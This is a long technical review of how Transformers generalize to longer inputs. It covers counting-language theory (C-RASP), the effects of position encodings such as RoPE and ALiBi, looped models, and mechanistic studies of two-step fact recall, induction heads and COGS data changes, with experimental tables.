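balanced(i) = opens(i) equals closes(i), and errors(i) is 0

For the string `())(`, the program computes these values:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| opens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| closes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| errors | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| balanced | no | yes | no | no |

The string has two brackets of each kind, but the program rejects it because the third is a closing bracket with no open bracket to match.

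Attention can carry out each count. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) explains that a head whose query and key matrices are zero gives every visible token the same weight, so it outputs the fraction of those tokens that meet the condition. At position 4, both fractions are 2/4. The two fractions have the same denominator, so comparing them gives the same result as comparing the counts. The program does not depend on the length of the string.

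C-RASP can't express parity because the language can compare counts but can't compute remainders. As the number of ones rises from zero, the result of a comparison such as "more ones than zeros" changes only once, while parity changes with every additional one. A fixed number of comparisons therefore can't compute parity for arbitrarily long strings, and nesting counts inside other counts doesn't help.

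### A guarantee for an idealized learner

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, turned part of the RASP-L conjecture into a theorem. Their learner works with a context window of n tokens. It considers Transformers that give the correct output on every input of up to n/2 tokens, and picks one whose complexity is close to the minimum. Complexity includes the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision and the size of the parameters, plus the term

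Σ (p₁ᵀ Kᵀ Q p_j)²

where p₁ and p_j are position vectors, Q and K are the query and key matrices, and the sum runs over all layers, heads and positions j. This term penalizes attention scores that come from position alone, so it discourages heads from attending to distant positions that never occurred together in training.

If a suitable fixed algorithm solves the task at every length, then for all sufficiently large n, the algorithm the learner chooses is also correct on inputs between n/2 and n tokens long. This is because the limit on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms to choose from, and the learner rejects each wrong one once the training inputs reach a length where it fails.

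The position encoding determines which algorithms count as suitable. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) summarizes the result as a guarantee for tasks in plain C-RASP with NoPE, and for tasks in a larger class, C-RASP[Pos], with absolute encodings. The extra position information can be periodic, such as whether a position is odd or even, or local, such as which token comes just before. Plain C-RASP can't check whether a string of identical letters has an even length, because that requires finding the remainder when the length is divided by 2. With periodic position vectors, a model only has to compare the two ends of the string.

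The theorem covers neither RoPE nor ALiBi, and the learner it assumes differs from ordinary training. That learner fits every input of length up to n/2 exactly, and it minimizes complexity directly rather than following gradients. It is also restricted to Transformers in which position vectors have the same effect wherever the input starts within the window. Huang and colleagues call this a substantive condition but consider it natural for the problem. They also argue that wide networks with standard initial parameters tend to keep the position term small without an explicit penalty.

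Despite these idealizations, C-RASP has predicted experimental results well. According to *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025), Huang and colleagues' trained models generalized on the algorithmic and formal-language tasks that C-RASP[Pos] can express and failed on those it can't. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) describes models trained on regular languages, sets of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognize. The training strings had up to 200 symbols and the test strings up to 500. Across random seeds, accuracy stayed high for languages in C-RASP and fell steadily with length for the others.

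### How long the training strings must be

The theorem guarantees that a sufficient training length exists but doesn't specify it. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reports that no general method can compute a sufficient length for C-RASP. A version with finite precision has a bound, but it is exponential. These are worst cases, and trained Transformers often generalize after training on much shorter strings. The same paper derives a polynomial bound for compressed strings, in which a long run of one repeated letter takes up little space.

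Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, calculate a length C such that if two NoPE models agree on every string of up to C letters, they agree on all strings. The result applies to models that round every number to one of a fixed set of values. The proof uses a machine to compare the two models. The machine reads the string and moves between states but can never return to a state it has left, so if the models can disagree, a disagreement must appear within a limited number of moves.

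One of the two formulas for C is

C₁ = (rL + s choose s)

where L is the number of layers in the larger model, s is the number of letters in the alphabet and r is a constant that depends on the number format. With two letters, doubling the layers roughly quadruples this bound. With a vocabulary of thousands of tokens, it becomes astronomically large. The result also doesn't cover the bracket program, since a machine with a fixed number of states can't track brackets nested arbitrarily deep.

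Henry and colleagues then ask how many random training strings are necessary. For N strings of up to K letters, they prove with high probability that

error on longer strings ≤ B / (N · a)

where B depends on the models and a is the probability of at least C successes in K attempts, each with probability 1/s. Every letter has at least this chance of moving the machine to a new state, so a is the chance that a string is long and varied enough to reveal any difference.

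With a two-letter alphabet and C = 10, a is only 1/1,024 for strings of length K = 10 but 0.59 for K = 20, so the longer strings give the same guarantee with about 600 times fewer examples. Increasing K to 40 brings a close to 1, which reduces the number of strings needed by another 40% but doubles their length. When K is below C, the theorem gives no guarantee however many strings the model sees. The experiments also supported the prediction that longer training strings can help more than additional short ones.

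The learner, again idealized, draws random parameters until one setting fits the data, so it is more likely to find a function that many settings produce. Under this assumption, a large model needs fewer examples to learn a simple rule than one would expect from its parameter count.

In 2025, Zachary Izzo, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee bounded how long training inputs need to be by analyzing when a model's computation on short inputs can simulate its computation on long ones. Han, Chai and Wang (2026) point out in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* that this bound has to be evaluated on a trained model, so it can't be used to rank position encodings before training.

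### Loops that grow with the input

A model that repeats its layers more times on longer inputs can run loops, which RASP-L forbids. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* defines n-RASP-L, a class of programs that repeat the same RASP-L steps a number of times that depends on the input. The class includes programs for parity, addition and copying with repeated symbols.

For parity, one possible loop keeps a running answer at the last position. On each pass it flips the answer if the last digit is 1, then shifts all digits one place to the right. For `1011`, the answer starts at even and becomes odd, even, even and odd over four passes.

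A Transformer of fixed depth can also compute parity with suitable parameters, but the loop makes the computation simpler. For other tasks, extra depth adds computing power. Suppose the input is a list of shuffles of five cards and the output is the cards' final order. Altabaa and colleagues cite a proof that no Transformer of fixed depth can solve this task for lists of every length. The proof assumes the standard conjecture that the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are different.

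With suitable parameters, a looped model could apply one shuffle per pass. It could also combine neighboring shuffles in pairs, which reduces a list of 1,024 to 512, then 256, and gives the answer after ten passes. A list of 2,048 would take one more pass through the same layers. In experiments, however, looped models often became unstable when they ran for more passes than in training.

The limits on fixed-depth Transformers also apply only to a single forward pass, so a decoder can get around them by writing intermediate steps in a scratchpad.

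### Copying from K places back

None of this explains why training selects one solution over another. Singh and colleagues studied that question with the task of copying the token K places before the last one, which is simple enough to analyze exactly. They trained a single attention head, without a feed-forward network, on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 20 and tested it on sequences of up to 48 tokens.

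With RoPE, a preference learned at length 16 still applies at length 48, unless a distance that never occurred in training gets a higher score.

Whether this happens depends on how the rotations line up. Averaged over tokens, the score for a token x places back is proportional to

φ(x) = Σ r_m cos((x − K)θ_m + ε_m)

where θ_m is the rotation speed of pair m, r_m is its strength and ε_m is how far its query and key are from lining up at distance K. If every ε_m is zero, every cosine equals 1 at x = K, so no other distance can score higher. If the errors are large, an untested distance can win.

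The trained heads were close to the aligned solution. For K = 3, the average query and the average key had a cosine similarity of 0.87 after rotation by three places and −0.40 without rotation. The preferred distance was correct in every run and at every length. Singh and colleagues prove that only exact alignment gives the target the highest score the formula allows, but they don't prove that gradient descent always gets close to exact alignment.

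A control experiment shows that the encoding alone doesn't explain the result. The control models kept RoPE but had no softmax, so the raw scores directly weighted the tokens. For K = 2, their accuracy was 96% at length 16 but 7% at length 48, close to the 5% expected from guessing. Models with softmax got 100% at both lengths. The relative encoding transfers whatever rule the head has learned, even if that rule is bad. Without softmax, the models learned scores that worked at the distances seen in training but were more or less arbitrary at others.

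**Learned absolute positions** fail because the vectors beyond the 16th are untrained. At longer lengths, the head attended most to some fixed position within the training range, and accuracy fell to about 7%. Interpolating between the trained vectors, reusing the last one or rescaling the position numbers didn't help.

The same thing happened in a model with two layers and four heads that had to shift a whole sequence by three places. At length 48, the model was 100% accurate with RoPE but only 37% accurate with the absolute encoding. With the absolute encoding, it was still accurate at the 16 trained positions, a third of the sequence, but at chance level on the rest.

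This seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' guarantee for absolute encodings, which covers tasks like this one, but the training setups differ. Singh and colleagues always started inputs at the first position. In Huang and colleagues' theory, short inputs start at different points within a long window, so training also uses the later position vectors and requires them to have the same effect as earlier ones. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues similarly put several examples into one context.

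ALiBi solved K = 1 with about 97% accuracy but reached only 11 to 13% for K = 2, where it attended to the previous token instead. Its penalty favors nearer tokens, so to attend farther back, the head has to lower the nearer tokens' scores based on their content. This works for K = 1, where the only nearer token is the current one. For K = 2, the head would also have to do this for the previous token, which can be any of the 20 symbols and is independent of the target.

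### How attention thins out

Even with the correct preference, dilution lowered RoPE's accuracy for K = 1 from 1.00 at length 12 to 0.83 at length 48. Singh and colleagues fitted the weight a on the correct token with

1/a = 0.82 + 0.022(n − 1)

for a sequence of n tokens. This gives a weight of 94% at length 12 and 54% at length 48. Accuracy falls more slowly than the weight because the output only has to favor the correct symbol over each of the other 19.

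The loss depends on the task and the design. For K = 2, accuracy stayed at 1.00 up to length 48, although attention became more spread out there too. Wider heads have more rotation speeds, which sharpen the attention peak at the correct distance. Splitting the same width among four narrower heads lowered the peak attention at length 48 from 69% to 30%. The model with the T5 bias also learned K = 2, but its accuracy fell to 0.44 because many distant tokens share one bias and together draw attention away from the correct token.

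Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by multiplying attention scores by log n. If the correct token's score then exceeds every other score by 2 log n, each other token gets 1/n² of the correct token's weight. Together, the other tokens get less than 1/n of that weight, so the correct token's share of attention rises with length. Standard Transformers don't scale scores this way, which is another reason a solution in the theory may not work as well in practice.

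### Testing an encoding before training

Han and colleagues describe a way to predict which encodings suit a task without training a Transformer. They fit only the part of the attention score that comes from position, on sequences of length 20, then apply the same parameters to longer sequences. They measure the share of new positions at which the highest score falls on the correct token.

For relative encodings whose score has a single highest peak, they prove that this share approaches 100% only if the task requires the same distance at almost every new position and the encoding can peak at that distance. RoPE meets both conditions when the target is always five places back. ALiBi's position score always peaks at the current token, so it fails the second condition whenever the target is an earlier token. Copying from half a sequence back fails the first condition because the distance grows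 with sequence length.

The table compares their measure with the accuracy of trained models at length 60, in percent. Guessing would score about 8%.

| Encoding and target | Position part only | One layer, one head | Two layers, four heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, five places back | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| RoPE, previous token | 100 | 87 | 85 |
| RoPE, half the sequence back | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| Learned absolute, previous token | 0 | 8 | 8 |
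| Learned absolute, first token | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sinusoidal, three places back | 25 | 22 | 11 |
| ALiBi, previous token | 0 | 18 | 100 |
| NoPE, first token | 0 | 16 | 100 |

Learned absolute position encodings do well when the target is always the first token, because its position is the same at every sequence length. Neither kind of encoding is better in general, since each suits a different kind of target.

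The sinusoidal result shows that generalizing solutions can exist without training finding them. Han and colleagues prove that suitable parameters exist for any fixed distance at every length. Fitting at length 20 doesn't produce them, and the trained models didn't learn them either.

In one-head models, the measure perfectly separated the six combinations of encoding and task that generalized from the 29 that didn't. But a simple rule of thumb, relative encodings for fixed distances and absolute encodings for fixed positions, did about as well, so the measure is more useful for explaining the rule than for improving on its predictions. In deeper models, a high score still usually meant success, but a low score no longer meant failure, because these models could also use token content to find the target.

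When selecting the previous token with ALiBi, Han and colleagues' one-head models scored 18%, compared with about 97% in Singh and colleagues' experiments. Both groups agree that ALiBi's position score can't select this token without help from content, so the models must differ in how well they learned to use content. The slope may be one reason. Press and colleagues' formula would give a single head a slope of 1/256, which barely distinguishes neighboring tokens, but would give one of four heads a slope of 1/4. The steeper slope would also explain why the larger model reached 100%.

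### Why RoPE still fails on many tasks

RoPE looks much better here than in Kazemnejad and colleagues' comparison, where it ranked near the bottom. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. RoPE makes it easy for a model to attend to tokens at a particular distance. That is the wrong rule for copying and reversal, because the correct distance depends on input length. If all training inputs are short, though, attending at a set of fixed distances may fit them as well as searching by content.

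Nevermann and Gros's models also had to copy over a range of delays. The rotations can't align exactly at several distances at once, and without exact alignment, scores at untested distances may not be low. This is an inference from the one-head theory, and neither group tested it in those models.

For large language models, Singh and colleagues attribute RoPE's decline to attention spreading over more tokens. This dilution alone can't explain why the perplexity of Kazemnejad and colleagues' model trained on code rose more than a hundredfold when the context grew from 1,024 to 1,400 tokens. By the dilution formula, a token with 50% of the attention at 1,024 tokens would still have 42% at 1,400. Small losses can add up over many layers, but such a sharp rise suggests that some heads gave high scores to tokens at distances that didn't occur in training.

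### Seven theories on the same tasks

Altabaa and colleagues compared the predictions of seven theories with the performance of trained models. For length generalization, they trained on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested on sizes up to 256. They combined three model sizes with nine position encodings, including RoPE, ALiBi, the T5 bias, Shaw's relative embeddings, sinusoidal positions and NoPE with and without a start token. They trained each of the 27 designs five times per task. They counted a task as solved if at least one run stayed above 90% at every size, after adjusting for guessing.

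The table shows how many of the results each theory predicted correctly. The last row, calculated from the same results, is for comparison.

| Theory | How it models a Transformer or a task | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | Counts over all earlier tokens | 13 of 16 |
| Star-free | Each head attends to exactly one token | 10 of 16 |
| AC⁰ | Circuits of fixed depth with AND, OR and NOT gates | 8 of 16 |
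| TC⁰ | The same, with gates that compare a weighted sum to a threshold | 8 of 16 |
| MPC | Computers that exchange messages in a few rounds | 8 of 16 |
| BAPO | A limited flow of information from earlier to later tokens | 8 of 16 |
| Sensitivity | How often changing one bit changes the answer | 5 of 6 |
| Always predicting failure | | 10 of 16 |

Only C-RASP and the sensitivity theory clearly predict better than the assumption that models always fail, and the sensitivity theory applies to just six of these tasks. The weak results for TC⁰ and MPC aren't surprising, because these theories mainly rule tasks out. A task they allow may still require parameters that training never finds.

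C-RASP sometimes predicts that models will generalize when they don't, and sometimes predicts failure when they do generalize. The second error occurs on a task called 1-hop induction, in which the model finds the last earlier occurrence of the current symbol and outputs the symbol that followed it. For `a c b a`, the answer is `c`. Five of the 27 designs generalized on this task. C-RASP predicts failure because its counts give every token equal weight, while real attention can look up a token by content. This difference also affects efficiency. Altabaa and colleagues prove that, on a family of lookup tasks, the size of the smallest C-RASP program grows exponentially, while the width needed for one softmax head grows only linearly.

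C-RASP predicts success on brackets nested at most four deep, but no design generalized to the longest strings. With unlimited nesting and one type of bracket, only one of 135 runs did, using a medium-sized NoPE model with a start token. This is consistent with the counting program, which also needs no position encoding, but training rarely found such a solution.

C-RASP correctly predicts that parity won't generalize to longer strings, but the explanation behind that prediction may be wrong. In a separate experiment, four-layer RoPE models couldn't learn parity even for strings of eight bits. After training on 65,536 examples, drawn from only 256 possible strings, they got between 50 and 59% of training examples right. Memorizing 256 answers would have been enough, so the inability to compute remainders at every length can't explain this failure.

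The sensitivity theory explains this better. A function's sensitivity is the number of bits in a string that would each change the output if flipped. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so parity's sensitivity equals the length of the string. For majority, which asks whether at least half of the bits are ones, sensitivity grows on average only with the square root of the length. Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin proved that Transformers computing functions as sensitive as parity lie in isolated, sharp minima, where small changes to the parameters greatly increase the loss. Training is unlikely to find such minima.

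Training also caused other failures. Models couldn't learn to check whether a graph contained a given edge when they received feedback only on the final answer. They learned it when the question came first and they received feedback on every edge. One design with Shaw's relative embeddings then generalized to graphs eight times larger than the training graphs.

No position encoding worked best on every task. Sinusoidal positions generalized when the model had to look up one of the first 20 positions by number, relative encodings generalized on 1-hop induction, and only NoPE generalized on brackets with unlimited nesting. Current theory can explain some of these cases individually, but it can't yet predict which encoding will lead training to a general solution on a new task.

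## What is found inside trained networks

Researchers examine the internals of trained models to check explanations of where a network stores a fact or how it finds the token it copies, because accuracy alone can't show this. They mainly use three methods. They can pass an intermediate layer's vector through the output layer to see which token it most resembles (the logit lens). They can replace an internal vector with one from another input and see how the answer changes (patching). They can also compare attention patterns, the weights that heads give to each token. Logit lens readouts and attention patterns reveal what information is available at some point in the network, while patching can test whether the network uses it.

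### Where the second fact is stored

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an ordinary eight-layer decoder on two-step chains, such as the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". Kohli and colleagues later gave the same kind of chain to looped models. In both experiments, 95% of the facts also occurred in training chains, while the other 5% appeared only on their own.

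The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but by then its accuracy on new chains made from the 95% had never exceeded 9.2%. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it got almost all of them right. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking. On chains made from isolated facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps, and larger models did no better.

To find out how the model answered the chains it could solve, the researchers changed one input token, copied a single internal vector from the changed run into the original run, and counted how often the prediction changed. In the circuit they found, the first five layers retrieve the example's performer and store "John Lennon" in the vector at the word "performer", while the vector at "spouse" holds the second relation. The last three layers combine the two vectors, retrieve the fact about Lennon's marriage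 and output "Yoko Ono".

When the model had only memorized its training data, "John Lennon" could already be read from the vector at layer 5, but that vector had very little influence on the answer. Its influence grew during grokking, so at that stage the model was mostly learning the second lookup. The researchers explain the change by how much each solution has to store. Memorizing everything takes 40,000 facts plus 273,600 chains, while the two-step circuit needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 entries. Weight decay, which penalizes large parameters, should favor the solution that stores less, and stronger weight decay did make grokking happen sooner.

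The failure comes from a missing second copy, since training puts a fact in the upper layers only if it occurs as the second step of some chain. Readouts supported this explanation by showing that, for chains of isolated facts, layer 5 still contained the correct middle entity and the second relation, so the failure came after that layer.

When the same kind of model had to compare two people's ages, it retrieved both ages in parallel in the lower layers and compared them in the upper ones. It generalized to isolated facts without weight sharing because it needed only one copy of each fact. A general inability to use isolated facts therefore doesn't explain the problem with two-step chains.

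Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested the explanation by removing certain facts from the second step of every training chain but leaving them in first steps. The model then failed on test chains that needed those facts in the second step, while its performance on other chains didn't change.

### What sharing changes

If the upper layers lack a copy of the fact, letting them use the lower layers' parameters should help. Wang and colleagues shared parameters between the first four layers and the last four, so that one block ran twice. The model then generalized to chains of isolated facts, although much later than to other chains. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeats this experiment with each combination of facts. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Chained" facts also occurred in training chains.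 The last column uses ordinary-language questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts.

| First fact | Second fact | Separate layers | Shared, GPT-style | Shared, Llama-style | Shared, GPT-style, Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chained | Chained | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Isolated | Chained | Partial, late in training | 97 | 99 | 98 |
| Chained | Isolated | Near chance | 97 | 83 | 79 |
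| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance | 84 | 54 | 66 |

With separate layers, the model failed whenever the second fact was isolated, as the storage explanation predicts. Sharing weights across layers removed most of these failures in the GPT-style model but fewer in the Llama-style one.

Sharing parameters isn't enough by itself. The second pass receives "John Lennon" as an internal vector rather than a word, and that vector has to resemble what the block gets when the name is in the input. Zhang and colleagues compared the two vectors for the same entity just after the first layer of each pass. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was 0.81 with shared layers and about zero at the same depths in the model with separate layers. The model with shared layers had to learn this common format during training, which may be why it took so long to generalize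 to isolated facts.

The researchers also found a remedy that doesn't use weight sharing. They took a trained model with separate layers and further trained only its upper layers on isolated facts, presented as internal vectors. Accuracy on the failing chains rose substantially, although this extra training contained no chains. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that a small change to the training data also works, though often through a shortcut rather than two real steps. The obstacle is thus that a fact is missing where the second step needs it, and weight sharing is one way to put it there.

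### Information the network doesn't use

Readouts alone would have given a misleading picture of these models. Ye and colleagues could read the middle entity from layer 5 in 92% of cases while the model was still memorizing and couldn't answer new chains. Later, the model could answer chains of two chained facts but not chains that began with an isolated fact. The middle entity was still readable in 81% of these isolated cases, and in 99% when the researchers first passed the vector through the remaining layers.

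Patching results followed the model's behavior more closely. Ye and colleagues took the vector for the middle entity from one question and inserted it into another with a different second relation. If the vector works as "John Lennon" and the new relation is "birthplace", the model should answer "Liverpool". The swap almost never worked during memorization but often worked once the model could generalize. By then, the vectors for the same entity had become similar, whichever fact had led to it.

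The same caution applies to comparisons of attention patterns, including the one in which NoPE's patterns most resembled those of the T5 bias, because networks with similar patterns may use the attended information differently. Patching is better evidence, but it shows only what causes the answer in a trained network. To show that a design choice produced the circuit, researchers also have to train networks with and without that choice, as in the experiments on shared layers.

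### One block, several computations

Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, tested whether looped models repeat one learned step, as they are often described as doing. The model was given a start node in a graph where every node has one outgoing arrow, and had to name the node eight arrows away. The researchers trained a two-layer block to do this in either eight loops or six, with feedback only on the final answer. They then passed the state after each loop through the output layer.

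Sharing weights across loops doesn't ensure that every loop does the same thing. With eight loops, the obvious solution is to follow one arrow per loop. One trajectory mostly did this, but another mostly moved two nodes per loop and reached the target early. Six loops are too few to follow one arrow per loop, and the predictions advanced at an irregular pace. All these trajectories reached the same answer, and the models stayed there when the researchers ran them for up to 16 loops.

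Because readouts can mislead, the researchers also froze a six-loop model and trained a linear layer to adjust its vectors before a seventh loop. This layer treats each token separately, so it can't follow an arrow by itself. One version made the seventh loop move one node past the answer with 99.6% accuracy on unseen graphs, compared with 48.2% without the adjustment. Another version made it move two nodes with 98.2% accuracy. The block's parameters were the same in all three cases, and only the vectors entering it differed.

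Much of the choice between one node and two depends on attention. The researchers copied the second layer's attention pattern from a two-node run into a one-node run without changing the values it averaged. This raised the share of two-node answers from 0.1% to 65.9%, and copying in the other direction raised the share of one-node answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. They chose the three models they tested because the models' readouts showed both speeds, so the results don't show how common such flexibility is.

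Feedback during training also affected what the block could do. The researchers trained five pairs of eight-loop models, with both models in a pair starting from the same parameters. One model got feedback only after the last loop. The other got it after every loop, with the target one node further each time. The researchers then froze the models and trained new linear layers to steer an extra loop.

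| Feedback in training | Steered to move one node | Steered to move two nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 66.5% | 50.5% |
| After every loop | 100% | 13.2% |

*When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) also concludes that how a looped model converges depends on training pressure rather than on recurrence itself.

The usual explanation of why weight sharing helps includes two claims. The first, which the two-step chains support, is that anything the block has learned is available on every pass. The second is that the network will repeat a single step, so more loops carry out more steps. Training doesn't guarantee this, because the loss is equally low if the model takes two steps at a time or follows a schedule that fits only eight-step walks. This may be one reason extra loops extended the range of Kohli and colleagues' models so little.

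However, the experiment doesn't show that irregular routes harm generalization. Every question asked for exactly eight steps, so stopping at the eighth node was correct, and the comparison didn't test whether models that move one node per loop do better on longer walks. Moving one node per loop may not be enough for a model to generalize to longer walks. In a separate set of models, the researchers trained a linear layer to make every loop move one node for 16 loops. Accuracy was 97% in loops 9 to 16 but fell to 35% in loops 17 to 32.

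In looped language models, a single loop may perform more than one step of an algorithm. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that the repeated block tends to go through the same stages as the layers of an ordinary Transformer. When the internal states weren't stable, the block's function could drift from loop to loop.

### Fast and slow rotations in RoPE

RoPE rotates pairs of numbers in each head's queries and keys at different speeds, but trained models use these speeds very unevenly. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) measured the average length of each of the 128 pairs in the queries and keys of Google's language model Gemma 7B, and found most of the length in the slowest pairs. A pair whose length is close to zero adds almost nothing to the attention score, however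 it rotates. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) reports that a much smaller model, with 124 million parameters, also used only a few of the available speeds.

The heads that did rely on the fastest pairs attended by position. In Gemma's first layer, one attended to the current token and another to the previous token, whatever those tokens were. Their queries and keys were close to the aligned arrangement that Singh and colleagues found in small models. Fast pairs produce a sharp attention peak because they fall out of alignment within a token or two. A NoPE head can't produce such a pattern from the tokens' vectors alone, because tokens with the same vector always get the same score.

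The slow pairs hardly turn between neighboring positions, so their contribution depends mainly on content. Barbero and colleagues suspect that Gemma uses them to match meanings, but point out that this can't work at every length. At the standard setting, the slowest pair turns by about 1/10,000 of a radian per token. Over Llama 3's 128,000-token context, it would make two full turns, and a matching token could get a low score just because of its distance. They think this explains why Llama 3 uses a setting that makes the slowest pair turn about 50 times slower.

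To test this idea, they trained models with 2 billion parameters and removed the rotation from the slowest quarter of the pairs. On the Wiki dataset, this lowered perplexity from 4.463 to 4.441. NoPE's perplexity was 4.859. Removing the rotation from the fastest quarter instead also lowered perplexity slightly on Wiki, to 4.459, but raised it on the other dataset. All the models trained and ran with contexts of 8,000 tokens, so the comparison doesn't show whether slow rotations cause failures on longer inputs.

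In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) swapped blocks of text and checked whether each head's attention followed the words or stayed at the same positions. In models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, attention that followed the words used slow pairs, while attention that stayed in place used moderately fast ones. The fastest pairs produced nearly uniform attention, which differs somewhat from the findings in Gemma 7B. The researchers also controlled which speeds were available in small one-head models. Heads restricted to slow pairs failed at a task that depended on position, and heads restricted to fast pairs did poorly at one that depended on content. This is evidence that the available speeds cause the difference in behavior, at least for a single head.

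A division into fast pairs for position and slow pairs for meaning may be too simple. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, argue that slow pairs also encode position, only more coarsely, and that the training data determine which speeds a model uses. If the relevant information lies up to W tokens back, they calculate that the most useful speed is

θ = π / W

At this speed, a pair makes half a turn over W tokens. A faster pair would turn more than halfway, and two different distances can then look the same. The researchers tested the formula on artificial sequences made of blocks of related tokens, with block lengths B between 32 and 2,048. The trained models used an average speed of about 3.02/B, close to the predicted π/B.

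They also trained a model on sequences of eight labeled items, where the answer was always the label of the fifth. "Attend to the middle" and "attend a fixed distance back" both fit these data. With 16 items, the model still attended the same fixed distance back. When the researchers halved all rotation speeds (a method called position interpolation), the model's attention moved toward the middle. The learned parameters were the same in both cases, so the rotation speeds determined which rule the model followed on longer inputs.

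### Finding tokens by content

Trained Transformers often use induction heads to find a token whose distance from the current position varies. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Suppose the sequence is `7 4 9 2 5 7` and the model should continue the repeated pattern with 4. A head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it, so the vector at 4 also contains the information "preceded by 7". At the second 7, the induction head attends to the vector with this information and copies the 4.

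Position matters mainly in the first step, where the distance is always one. The second step searches by content, so the repeated segments can be longer or farther apart than in training. As in the copying tasks, repeated symbols can make this search ambiguous.

Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, observed this mechanism develop in a model with two single-head attention layers and RoPE. Training sequences contained a repeated segment of 10 to 19 tokens. Test sequences used a 25-token segment and different symbol frequencies. After about 2,000 training steps, errors on both familiar and new sequences dropped abruptly. At the same time, the first head's output came to match what the second head searches for. A one-layer model learned only which symbols were common. The two-layer model also failed to generalize within 20,000 steps when training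 included fewer than 740 different segments, and could memorize the segments instead.

Large language models contain many heads of both kinds, so researchers can remove some and observe what the model loses. Song and colleagues did this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the models solved step by step. They zeroed the attention weights of the heads that scored highest as induction heads, and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

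| Model | No heads removed | 100 induction heads | 100 random heads | 250 induction heads | 250 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 59% | 21% | 52% | 1% | 50% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 89% | 92% | 90% | 51% | 87% |

Removing 250 random heads did not do the same damage, so the effect depends on which heads are removed. Llama 3 performed just as well without 100 of its induction heads, so other parts of the network may be able to do the same job. The models also relied more on induction heads when the task was unfamiliar. Removing 50 of them barely affected accuracy on ordinary questions about names and categories, but sharply reduced it when arbitrary symbols replaced the names or labels.

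In the two-layer model, two heads are the whole mechanism, and researchers can follow a token through every step. In a 70-billion-parameter model, removing heads shows that the answers depend on them, but it doesn't show what else contributes or whether RoPE made these heads easier to learn. Testing RoPE's effect would require training the same large model with a different position encoding.

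## Experiments that keep the architecture and change the data or training

Switching off early stopping raised accuracy on COGS from 35% to 65% with the same network. Some other failures that look architectural may come from the training data, the output format or the training procedure. Researchers test this by keeping the network fixed and changing one of these. If the failure disappears, the architecture was capable of the general solution. The architecture may still matter, because a different design might have found that solution with the original data and training.

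### The notation of COGS

*ReCOGS* contains the strongest evidence that an output format can cause failures. Its experiments used small Transformers with two layers per stack and learned absolute positions, and ran 20 random seeds for each version of the data.

COGS formulas write each variable as three tokens, `x`, `_` and a number, and the first two carry no information. The first change removed them, which raised accuracy from 74% to 92% on names that appear only as subjects in training but are tested as objects. For names that appear only in isolation in training, accuracy in object position rose from 62% to 81%. Removing the tokens probably helped because `x` is so frequent. In the training formulas, a comma precedes `x` 44,846 times but precedes "Emma", the most common name, only 4,279 times, so the decoder learns to write `x` where a name belongs.

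The second change concerned deeper nesting. COGS numbers its variables by word position, so a more deeply nested sentence also needs higher numbers. If the highest number in training is 47, the token `48` still has its random starting vector at test time. The researchers joined existing training examples end to end and renumbered the variables, which made the examples longer without nesting anything more deeply. With up to 3,072 of these examples added to the training data, the models scored far above the previous bests of 25% on nested clauses and 35% on nested prepositional phrases. Most of the apparent failure on deeper structures was therefore a failure on longer sequences. Relative position encodings hadn't helped, probably because they don't train the output token `48`.

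The hardest COGS test puts a prepositional phrase on the subject ("The cake on the plate burned"), though the training data has such phrases only on objects. A learner could reasonably conclude that subjects never take them. The variable numbering makes this conclusion more likely, because objects come late in the sentence and their phrases always have high variable numbers. The researchers tried several additions to the training data and got these accuracies, in percent.

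| Training data | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Original COGS | 0 | 0 |
| Some objects moved to the front of the sentence | 18.6 | 8.1 |
| The same, with "um" inserted at random | 20.5 | 8.7 |
| Phrases like "a leaf painting the spaceship", with a new label | 24.7 | 54.9 |
| The same phrases, with the label COGS uses for prepositional phrases | 82.7 | 88.7 |

The researchers attribute the original failure mostly to the variable names. The first two additions support this, since they change word positions without attaching a phrase to a subject. The last two do attach modifying phrases to subjects, and in the final row these phrases have the same label as those in the test. The jump to 83% therefore shows mainly that the model can learn the structure from very similar examples. Changing the positions alone accounts for about 20 points.

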